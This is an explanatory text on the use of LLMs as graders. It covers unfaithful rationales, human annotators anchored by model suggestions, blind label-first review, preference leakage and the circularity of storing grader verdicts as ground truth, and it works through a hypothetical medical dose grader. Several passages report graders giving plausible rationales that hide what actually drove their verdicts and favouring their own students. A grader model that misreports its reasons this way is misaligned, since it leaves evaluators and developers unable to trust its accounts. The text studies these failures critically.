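### Rationales that change when the verdict does not

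A label could also change the rationale without changing the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for this in five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries, so they were close in quality.

The researchers used five label conditions. In Blind, the grader saw no labels. In Truth, the labels said that an LLM had written summary 1 and a traditional program had written summary 2. The second label was false when the same LLM had written both summaries. Flip swapped these labels, and Placebo added an official-looking badge that carried no information. In Reveal-After, the grader gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then saw the Truth labels and could revise its verdict.

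The researchers compared the rationales by similarity. A program called an embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measured how alike the texts were. For rationales $x$ and $y$, the drift was

$$\delta(x,y) = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations that five graders wrote with and without labels, using a drift score that is 0 for identical texts. When the verdict was the same both times, the average drift was still 0.75 to 0.81 for all five graders. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the graders substantially rewrote their explanations.

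That figure is hard to believe. By the formula, a drift of 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries share most of their subject matter and should have a positive cosine. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text instead of adding labels, the drift with the same ordinary prompt was only 0.14 to 0.18. They may have calculated the larger numbers differently.

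A second measure was the share of rationales that were closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. Mistral 7B had the highest share, at about 0.43. Even for this model, more rationales were closer to the other description, so the measure is not good evidence that the rationales followed the labels.

Even a correct similarity score would be weak evidence about faithfulness. A low score can show that a rationale's wording or topic changed, but a grader might express the same reason in new words, and adding any text to a prompt can alter the output's wording. To tell whether labels matter, the evaluator would have to compare their effect with that of a trivial edit, such as an extra blank line. A high score can also mislead. "The response recommends a double dose" and "The response does not recommend a double dose" are nearly identical as text but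 support opposite verdicts. Even if GPT-4o's rationales had stayed the same word for word when the dates were swapped, they could still have left out the reason for the verdict.

### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no verdict at this stage and can't change the notes later. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the scores determine the verdict.

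The researchers compared this with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the grader to consider the same four criteria. The ranges in the table cover the five graders.

| Method | Ties without labels | Change in the share choosing summary 1 under Truth | Verdicts changed under Reveal-After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | +29 to +49 points | 76% to 85% |
| Four criteria | 71% to 84% | +55 to +71 points | 76% to 82% |
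| Evidence fixed first | 82% to 94% | −0.3 to +1 point | 5% to 22% |

Fixing the evidence nearly eliminated the effect of the labels, but the method mostly produced ties, and labels can't affect a grader that always declares a tie. Ties were usually right here, since of the 100 pairs that two people checked, one judged 94 equal and the other 92. The paper doesn't show whether the method still finds the better summary when there is one. It compares LLM summaries with clearly worse ones, but doesn't give those results separately for each method.

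Showing labels clearly changed the graders' verdicts, but it is also unclear how. When the labels were swapped (Flip), all five graders with the ordinary prompt chose summary 1 in 75% to 100% of pairs, compared with 46% to 55% without labels. A simple preference for the "LLM" label would have moved their choices to summary 2 instead.

The second row doesn't prove that structured reasoning makes graders easier to sway, because the printed prompt for that method asks for the verdict before the explanation. The grader may have decided before writing anything about the criteria. Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite effect with long reasoning. When they made the worse answer wordier, Qwen 3 4B's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

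The medical grader would fix its evidence by copying out the sentence that recommends a dose before deciding whether that sentence breaks the rule. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the response. A separate call to the grader, given only the quotation and the rubric, can then produce the verdict. The printed prompts include the labels while the grader takes its notes, so the labels could still affect which passages it quotes. Removing irrelevant labels at that stage is safer.

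Quotation can also lose context. If the chatbot writes, "Some websites say to take four tablets at once. Don't," a grader that quotes only the first sentence omits the warning. The evaluator should check the new method against human labels before adopting it.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

With an open model, the evaluator can read and edit all the reasoning text, as Hao and colleagues did. They excluded closed models because those models' reasoning is not public. A commercial interface may return a summary of the reasoning or nothing at all, and this can differ between versions of a model. The evaluator should check the provider's documentation for the exact version and record whether the saved text is raw reasoning, a summary or a rationale requested in the prompt.

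Each step away from the raw text can lose or add something. If a summary of the medical grader's reasoning doesn't mention a label, the raw text may still have mentioned it. If the summary gives the wrong packet limit, the mistake may have come from the summary rather than the grader. Even complete raw reasoning is only text that the model produced on the way to a verdict, so it can omit things that influenced the verdict.

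With raw text from an open model, the engineer can also test directly whether the reasoning affects the verdict. If the reasoning includes "the response warns against a double dose", the engineer can change "warns against" to "recommends", let the model continue from there and see whether the verdict changes. This test doesn't work on a summary, because the model didn't produce its verdict from the summary.

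### Finding faults with an imperfect rationale

An unfaithful rationale can still contain claims an engineer can check. Suppose an engineer finds that 12 of the rationales for the medical grader's 18 false alarms in the original check say the response "mentions" an excessive dose. That suggests the grader is misreading the criterion, so the engineer adds a sentence saying that warnings don't count as recommendations. If false alarms then fall on a fresh set of labelled responses, the change worked, whether or not the rationales described the true cause.

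Other rationales might reveal that the grader lacks a fact. For example, it may state that the limit is eight tablets a day when the limit on that product's packet is six. Adding the correct limit to the prompt is an easy fix, but you couldn't tell from the verdict alone that it was needed. A rationale can also reveal a software fault. If it ends "so this does not break the rule" but the recorded verdict is a violation, either the grader contradicted itself or the code misread the verdict. A program can search thousands of records for such conflicts.

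The same kind of reading can catch a grader that strays from the rubric, as when Zhang and colleagues found irrelevant considerations in the reasoning. For example, a grader that is meant to check doses should not criticise the chatbot's tone in its rationale.

A false statement in a rationale gives the engineer something specific to investigate, but a convincing rationale provides little assurance, because GPT-4o wrote plausible reasons even when a false date had determined its verdicts. An engineer who suspects that a particular factor affected a grade should change that factor and grade the response again instead of asking the grader whether it mattered.

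Decision models give the engineer no text to read. The engineer can still find the same faults by editing the responses and the rubric, but has to guess which edits to try.

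## Who should see the grader's reasoning, and when?

A rationale helps engineers find faults and labellers notice what they would otherwise miss. It also gives people grounds to contest or defend a decision. A developer who thinks the grader has flagged her chatbot unfairly can't contest the flag until she knows which sentence it was based on. An operator who delays a release may have to explain what the chatbot did wrong.

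*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading cases where a model disagrees with the human labels. These may reveal a human error, a verdict outside the permitted values, or a nuance that the model missed. For example, in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which had people and LLMs infer facts about speakers from their words, human annotators missed that an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian speaker, but an LLM caught it.

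One reason to withhold the grader's rationale is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion after seeing it. A fluent explanation could also make readers more confident without making them more accurate. How much this matters depends on the reader's job. Labellers supply the independent standard against which the evaluator checks the grader, so even a slight bias towards the grader's verdicts does damage. An engineer looking for faults doesn't need to be independent of the grader, as long as someone else supplies the labels.

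### Labels from people who saw a model's suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this pull in a pre-registered experiment (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025). The figures below come from their preprint, which reports 410 annotators, though their published conference abstract reports 350.

The study used 200 quotes from each of two sets of community conversations, one in New York about health and vaccination and one in Boston about local problems. Five people labelled each quote with themes from a fixed list, such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". A theme became a reference label for a quote if at least three of the five people chose it.

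For the New York quotes, one group of annotators saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 below each quote, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface. Schroeder and colleagues then repeated the version without the note twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and once with suggestions from GPT-4 on the Boston quotes.

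GPT-4's suggestions saved annotators no time. Annotators without them spent 54 seconds on each New York quote, and those with them spent 66 to 79 seconds. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. On the New York quotes, they reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as everyone else.

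Annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. Without seeing them, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested. When the suggestions were shown, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this shift.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to score GPT-4. Their measure was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's labels that the reference also contains) with recall $R$ (the share of the reference's labels that the model found):

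$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4's labels are the same in both columns below. Only the human labels differ.

| Theme | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Family and friends | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
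| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 themes | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The largest rise was 0.56, for health education and support. Llama's average rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators had seen its suggestions. The suggestions could also change a study's conclusions. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, with 4 quotes, but it had 19 in the assisted labels.

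Having five annotators offers little protection, because they all see the same suggestion. If the suggestion raises each annotator's chance of choosing a theme from 40% to 60%, the chance that at least three of the five choose it rises from 32% to 68%, so majority voting magnifies the suggestion's effect.

Taking suggestions from a different model than the one under test may help only partly. GPT-4's labels scored 0.62 against Llama's but 0.47 against people's, so labels biased towards Llama's would probably raise GPT-4's score too.

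The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The themes had no independently correct answer, and a suggestion may have reminded annotators of a theme they had overlooked. But even if the assisted labels were better, using them to test GPT-4 would be unfair because GPT-4 had helped produce them. The annotators were also crowdworkers on a task where people often disagree, so pharmacists applying a dose rule might be less influenced by suggestions.

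### What influenced labels do to the medical figures

In the original check of 200 responses, the grader and the pharmacists disagreed on 26. The pharmacists had labelled blind, without seeing the grader's verdict or rationale. Suppose they had seen both and adopted the grader's verdict in half of those cases. They would have accepted 9 of its 18 false alarms as violations and 4 of its 8 misses as harmless.

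| | Blind labels | Influenced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, labelled a violation | 32 | 41 |
| Flagged, labelled harmless | 18 | 9 |
| Not flagged, labelled a violation | 8 | 4 |
| Not flagged, labelled harmless | 142 | 146 |
| Raw agreement | 87% | 93.5% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 91% |
| Specificity | 89% | 94% |
| Corrected violation rate for the 2,000 new responses | 9.8% | 14.3% |
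| Simple 95% interval for that rate | 2.7% to 16.9% | 9.9% to 18.7% |

The grader and its 360 flags on the new responses are unchanged. The corrected rate rises because the influenced labels make false alarms look half as common, so the Rogan–Gladen formula removes fewer of them. The interval also narrows, so the worse estimate looks more precise. The influenced labels also raise the prediction-powered inference estimate, from 13% to 15.5%.

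If labellers adopt the grader's verdict in a share $a$ of disagreements, raw agreement rises from $A$ to

$$A + a(1-A)$$

whichever verdicts they adopt. The effect on the corrected rate depends on which ones. If the pharmacists accepted 13 false alarms and no misses, the corrected rate would be 17.9%. If they accepted all 8 misses and 5 false alarms, it would be 10.9%. Agreement is 93.5% in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how far the labels have distorted the score.

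These calculations treat the blind labels as correct. If the pharmacists had made mistakes in those 13 cases and the rationale had helped them notice, 14.3% would be the better estimate. No one can tell which happened from the influenced labels alone, but someone can examine the changes if there is a record of what each pharmacist decided before seeing the verdict.

### Do expertise and scepticism protect labellers?

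In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to each paragraph of four transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. For each transcript, one expert worked alone and another saw GPT-4's choices as suggestions.

GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% against the unaided labels to 71.4% against the assisted ones, and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. Suggestions may save more time on hour-long interviews than on short quotes.

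Each condition had only one expert per transcript, so differences between the experts could account for part of the change. GPT-4's precision rose from 31.4% to 84.9% on one transcript but only from 68.4% to 71.1% on another. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that expertise prevents anchoring.

An earlier stage of the same study suggests that a model can also influence the categories people think of. Two experts who started from GPT-4's list of 22 topics finished with 12, mostly by merging or deleting its suggestions. Two who started from nothing finished with 27. All four finally agreed on a list of 20 topics, five of which did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form. Pharmacists should therefore draft a rubric's criteria before they read the ones a grader proposes.

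In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's. Each table had a known correct answer, so the researchers could count how often people accepted a wrong figure.

People with a poor opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier, for fewer than half of the participants. Because attitudes were not randomly assigned, something else about the sceptics may explain the result. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones.

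Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have made alone. Still, the medical grader's typical error, treating a warning as a recommendation, is also a misunderstanding of a rule, so a quick review may miss it.

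Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A labelling form that asks for a reason only when the pharmacist disagrees with the grader would create the same incentive to agree, so the form should ask for a reason with every label or with none.

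### Showing the reasoning but hiding the verdict

The three experiments above tested suggested answers, not reasoning. Showing a grader's reasoning but hiding its verdict might keep the benefits of the rationale while avoiding anchoring. *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tested this on 500 remarks from conversations. For each of two tasks, four annotators first labelled the remarks alone, then read an LLM's reasoning about each one, without seeing the LLM's label, and could revise their own labels.

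| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Whether the remark states an opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

The jump in kappa to 0.98 comes from very few remarks. Annotators revised 0.74% of labels, or about four each, which can raise the raw agreement between two annotators by at most 1.5 percentage points. A rise that small can add 0.22 to kappa only if chance agreement is already about 93%, which requires one sentiment label to cover more than 90% of the remarks. When labels are this unbalanced, resolving a few disagreements changes kappa a lot.

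Higher agreement doesn't show higher accuracy either. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava did not compare the labels with correct answers, and they acknowledge that the reasoning may have given annotators a shared bias. Two pharmacists who read the same mistaken argument about a borderline response may both accept it and agree on the wrong label.

The paper argues that anchoring is unlikely because annotators revised few labels and did so in both directions, for example from positive to negative and from negative to positive. But annotators who followed the model's reasoning would also revise in both directions, because it would favour "positive" for some remarks and "negative" for others. A better test would compare the revisions with the model's hidden labels, especially where those labels are wrong.

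The *ReasonScaffold* experiment also lacked a group that took a second look without being shown any reasoning, so part of its gain may come from looking twice. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that agreement rose in all three of its tasks when people revised their own or their peers' answers. For film ratings, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

Hiding the medical grader's verdict does little if the pharmacist can still read its reasoning, because a sentence such as "The response tells the user that a double dose is fine" reveals the verdict. A neutral extract, such as the sentence that mentions a dose, reveals less, but it still directs the pharmacist's attention and may leave out a warning in the next sentence. Extracts are therefore safer to show in a later review than on the first reading.

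### Blind labelling and label-first review

Researchers have long faced the same problem when comparing a new medical test with a reference standard, such as a specialist's reading of a scan. If the specialist already knows the new test's result, she may read an ambiguous scan to match it, and the test will look more accurate than it is. Under STARD, a checklist for reporting such studies, researchers should state whether the people assessing the reference standard had access to the new test's results. QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in these studies, includes a question about whether the assessors interpreted the reference standard without knowing those results.

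The pharmacists' labels are the reference standard for the medical grader, so the pharmacists should see the question, the response, the rubric and the packet limit, but nothing the grader wrote. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) followed this rule when checking the reference answers of a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. A second annotator answered 180 items from the source passages and questions alone, without seeing the first annotator's answers.

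Some teams instead show annotators the LLM's labels and ask them to correct any mistakes. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected an LLM's emotion and sentiment labels for 40 texts, and agreed with the LLM on 70% to 80% of them. The researchers then tried blind labelling but went back to corrections for the next 160 texts. People may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, so agreement measured through corrections may be higher than agreement measured through blind labelling.

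Label-first review keeps the labels independent and still uses the grader to catch slips. *WhoSaidIt* used a version of it, revealing the model's outputs only after the annotators had made their own judgements. For the medical check, it could work as follows:

1. The pharmacists label all 200 responses blind, and the software locks those labels.
2. The evaluator calculates agreement, sensitivity and specificity from the locked labels.
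3. The pharmacists see the grader's verdict and rationale for the responses under review, and propose changes with a reason, such as "I misread the strength of the tablet".
4. Another pharmacist decides each disputed case after reading both arguments in random order, without knowing which one came from the grader.

The software should show the grader's output only after the pharmacists have finished the whole batch. If it showed the grader's verdict after each response, they would learn how the grader tends to score and might start to imitate it. The annotators in *ReasonScaffold* did not learn that there would be a second pass until they had finished the first, so they also had no reason to postpone difficult decisions.

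Reviewing only the 26 disagreements can inflate the grader's agreement with the pharmacists, because a change to any of those labels can only bring it closer to the grader's verdict. Suppose the pharmacists mislabelled 4 of the 26, and both they and the grader were wrong on another 4 responses. Reviewing only the disagreements would raise agreement from 87% to 89%. Reviewing every response would correct all eight labels and leave agreement at 87%, because four new mismatches would offset the four new matches. In research on medical tests, this one-sided rechecking is known as discrepant analysis, and statisticians have criticised it since the 1990s for making the new test look more accurate than it is.

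The evaluator should therefore mix a random sample of the agreements in with the disagreements under review, and weight the results as in a stratified sample. A new pharmacist who labels these responses blind is more likely to notice a shared mistake than one who has just read that the grader agrees with her. If there is no budget for this, the evaluator should still calculate agreement from the locked labels and can report the proposed corrections separately.

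The second stage takes time. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), experts with three to five years' experience took an average of 183 seconds to judge an LLM's explanation of a software bug, even with the developer's fix in front of them. They found 69.3% of the 1,756 explanations incorrect. At that speed, one pharmacist would need about ten hours to read the rationales for all 200 medical responses, or about 80 minutes for just the 26 disagreements. A rationale about a dose should be quicker to check than one about a program.

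The first stage takes little extra time when responses are short, if Schroeder and colleagues' timings are a guide. It could take much longer for long documents, since the experts in Choi and colleagues' study worked at less than half the speed without suggestions. An evaluator who doesn't have time to have everything labelled blind would do better to have fewer documents labelled than to let labellers see the grader's answers, because a smaller sample widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

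### What engineers gain from explanations

The rationales that help engineers find faults can also influence their idea of a correct grade. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to write prompts that would make GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets as they would. The participants revised their prompts at least four times based on GPT-4o's labels, with no human labels for comparison. Each participant then rated 50 new tweets by hand, and the researchers scored that participant's prompts against these ratings.

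Only 9 of the 20 participants finished with a more accurate prompt than they started with. Of the 8 who saw GPT-4o's explanations, 2 improved, compared with 7 of the 12 who did not see them. Those without explanations also made larger changes to their labelling rules. Many participants still wanted the explanations, and one reported getting "some insights to modify my rules" from them.

This is weak evidence that explanations hurt. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 20% of the time. He and colleagues assigned ten people to each group but moved two who turned the explanations off, so the final groups were not random. The group with explanations also started with more accurate prompts (59% against 51%), so it had less room to improve. Its prompts were still slightly more accurate at the end (56% against 54%).

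Participants rated the final 50 tweets without suggestions. Those who had seen explanations earlier agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the others. The groups are small, but if the difference is real, the explanations changed how people rated later tweets on their own. An engineer who has spent a week reading the medical grader's rationales is therefore a poor choice to label the next calibration set, even if the software hides the verdicts.

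He and colleagues recommend labelling 50 to 100 items before starting on the prompt. The software can then hide those labels and report only how accurate each new prompt is. For the medical grader, the engineer could read rationales freely while fixing the rubric, and the pharmacists' blind labels would show whether each change helped.

Reading the model's proposals may also be a poor use of an expert's time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared ways to improve a codebook, the instructions that annotators follow. A workflow called rationale labelling produced the largest gain in accuracy for a few hours of expert effort. When experts instead checked and edited revisions proposed by an LLM, the results were little or no better than when the LLM revised the codebook on its own.

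### What operators gain from justifications

An operator has to decide whether to trust particular flags, so a rationale is useful to her if it helps her tell right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task by asking nineteen undergraduates to judge whether an LLM's answers to competition maths problems were correct. Each saw eight answers alone and eight with the LLM's written justification.

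The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each condition had about 150 judgements, so the difference is roughly four judgements, which is too few to show that justifications do harm. But there is also no sign that they help people who can check the answer themselves.

Justifications made a large difference to weaker judges. Three LLMs that had to respond immediately were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the justification. Letting them reason before responding, without the justification, worked just as well, at 85.0%. An operator who knows nothing about medicines may gain more from a rationale than a pharmacist would, but is also less able to notice when it is wrong.

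Zhu and colleagues propose a measure of whether justifications help readers catch errors. It divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. It then averages the share of correct judgements that readers make with the justification in each group:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}}{4}$$

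TP and FN are right answers that the reader accepted and rejected, respectively. FP and TN are wrong answers that the reader accepted and rejected. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however often the model is right. Plain accuracy would not show this, because an operator who accepted all of the medical grader's verdicts in the original check would be right 87% of the time without catching any errors.

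More accurate models tended to score lower on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers were harder for readers to detect. Training on human preferences may contribute. After such training, one model's score on school arithmetic fell from 0.717 to 0.602 for wrong answers that readers had at first accepted. Better graders might therefore make fewer mistakes but defend them more convincingly. The readers in these tests were LLMs standing in for people, and they agreed only moderately with the students (kappa of about 0.5).

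Rewriting justifications in a clearer or simpler style did not reliably help. On factual questions, the scores of all three models tested improved when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. On maths, the scores improved when the justification showed where the model's other attempts disagreed. Both methods gave the reader new information about whether the answer was right.

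The most useful display for the medical operator would show the flagged sentence and its surrounding text next to the dose limit from the product's leaflet, so that she can compare the two before opening the rationale. A longer or more polished rationale would add nothing she could check.

Reading rationales is also a poor way to judge the overall violation rate. If the corrected rate of 9.8% is right, about 200 of the 360 flags on the new responses are false alarms, and each may come with a plausible rationale. The decision to delay the release should rest on the corrected rate and its interval, with individual responses as illustrations. If a developer contests the verdict on one of these responses, the operator can give her the sentence, the criterion and the rationale, then ask a pharmacist who has seen neither the verdict nor the complaint to label the response again.

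## Should a grader's outputs be stored as ground truth?

When a pharmacist relabels a contested response, the evaluator has both the grader's verdict and the pharmacist's label to save. A record that a particular grader, with a particular prompt, flagged the response on 3 March stays true even if the flag was a mistake. But if the evaluator saves the verdict as ground truth, later evaluations will rely on the claim that the response breaks the dose rule without checking it.

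A grader's outputs are worth keeping because an evaluator can't always recreate them. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper on how LLM graders can mislead research on search engines, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out that providers may retire or update a model without notice. If the medical grader's flag rate jumps after an update, the evaluator needs the old outputs to find out which verdicts changed.

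People argue for using a grader's verdicts as ground truth mainly because human labeling takes so long. At a minute each, a pharmacist would need about 167 hours to label 10,000 of the chatbot's answers. Specialist material takes far longer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports that finance professionals needed about an hour to write and verify each of 160 questions with its reference answer. According to Dietz and colleagues, Microsoft already uses OpenAI's GPT models to judge search results for Bing.

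*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that human labels may no longer be a reliable ground truth in some settings, and that graders trained on them inherit their biases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation pipelines either treat a grader's outputs as ground truth or adjust them using rules of thumb. A label's low cost is no evidence that it is right, and a wrong label can do more damage than a missing one if later graders learn from it.

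### How a stored error comes to look validated

The damage can happen in four steps:

1. The medical grader flags "No. Twice the packet dose could damage your liver", and the software saves "violation" in a column called "label".
2. A year later, an engineer builds a cheaper grader and uses that column as her reference labels.
3. She adjusts the prompt until the new grader reproduces the labels, including the false flags on warnings.
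4. She reports the agreement between the two graders as evidence that the new one is valid.

Suppose the column contains the old grader's verdicts on the 200 responses from the original check, where it agreed with the pharmacists on 87%.

| New grader | Agreement with the stored verdicts | Agreement with the pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the old grader | 100% | 87% |
| Grader that makes no errors | 87% | 100% |

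The engineer sees only the first column of figures, so she would choose the copy and reject the perfect grader. Because the copy would also appear to have perfect sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen correction would leave the new chatbot's flag rate at 18% instead of reducing it to 9.8%. If the developers train the chatbot to avoid flags, it may stop warning users about overdoses.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that this kind of justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix it. That is too strong if calibration includes labels from people who haven't seen the grader's verdicts, because those labels don't depend on the grader. Asking people to approve the stored verdicts is a much weaker safeguard, because people who are shown a model's labels tend to adopt them, as Schroeder and colleagues found.

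Dietz and colleagues measured the effect of circularity on 60 systems from a 2024 competition in finding passages that answer a question. Both people and an LLM grader called Umbrela had judged the passages. Before any changes to the systems, people and Umbrela disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored them again.

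The re-sorting improved the systems by human judgement, so using a grader inside a search engine can be a good idea. But Umbrela could no longer measure the improvement. Its judgements now differed from people's on 18% of pairs, and it gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while the same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72 when people judged them. This is an extreme case, because the systems had access to the exact grades used to score them. A developer who merely uses a similar grader would probably gain less.

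### Preference leakage

A grader can also influence an evaluation through the subject model's training data. Developers often train a small model, called a student, on text written by a larger one. If the larger model or a related model later grades the student, it may favour the style the student copied. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and tested for this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the larger models compare the students' responses on two benchmarks. For each student, the bias is

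$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}$$

where $w_{\text{own}}$ is the win rate it gets from the grader that wrote its training data, and $\bar w$ is the average of that win rate and the one from the other student's grader. The preference leakage score averages this over the two students. For example, if each grader gives its own student a 62% win rate and the other grader gives that student 38%, the score is 24%.

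| Models that wrote the training data and graded the students | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A difference in quality between the students can't explain the high scores, because both graders compared the same responses. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every high score involves Gemini, and the pair without it shows almost no leakage. With only three graders, much of the result could be due to one model's preferences.

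They varied the relationship between the grader and the author of the training data for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, using Mistral students.

| Author of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the grader's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the grader | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

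The second row shows that preferences can pass through an intermediate model, so an evaluator needs to know where the training data originally came from. The last row may understate the bias because its graders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, and random errors would move their win rates towards 50%.

The score fell to 5.2% when the researchers trained students on the larger models' choices between pairs of responses instead of on their text. This is the closest test to training a chatbot on stored verdicts, and it suggests that verdicts leak less than written answers do. The score was −2.7% when the researchers put a few of the larger models' answers in the prompt as examples, without any training.

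Graders could not reliably tell which responses came from their own students, so telling them to ignore the author would not help. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, so the text contained traces of its origin. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0, rewriting responses to remove their style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

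Li and colleagues also tested ways to reduce GPT-4's bias toward its students, using comparisons that humans had labeled. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its students than wrongly rejected them. An adjustment based on held-out data reduced this gap from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the prompt did not help.

*PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for graders of AI agents, illustrates how hard this overlap is to avoid. Three of its 25 graders had helped to build it, so the researchers marked those graders' scores as contaminated. They found no systematic self-preference when they compared each grader's accuracy on material it had generated with its accuracy on other material. But two of the three had also helped choose the benchmark's examples, and this comparison can't detect the effect of that choice. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*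 (2026) likewise warns against treating agreement between a grader and a subject model as independent verification.

### Reference answers written by a model

Krumdick and colleagues examined the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Fifteen were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

They corrected these references and added their 160 finance questions. Experts then labelled 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five LLM graders had to pick the correct response from pairs with one right and one wrong. The table shows each grader's kappa with the experts on questions the grader itself had answered wrongly.

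| Grader | No reference | Its own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

None of the graders benefited from its own reference on these questions, although the margins of error are too wide to show that the references did harm. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. A self-written reference therefore helps on questions the grader can already answer, where it is least needed. Newer models will answer more of the questions correctly, which may be why references by GPT-5.6 worked so well in Subramanian's tests, but an evaluator still has to find the ones they get wrong.

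Checking a model's references takes less work than writing new ones and is nearly as effective. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's references after people had verified them, and 0.46 when given none. This comparison leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, for which someone would have to correct or rewrite the reference. Deliberately wrong references reduced kappa to 0.21, well below the 0.46 for no reference.

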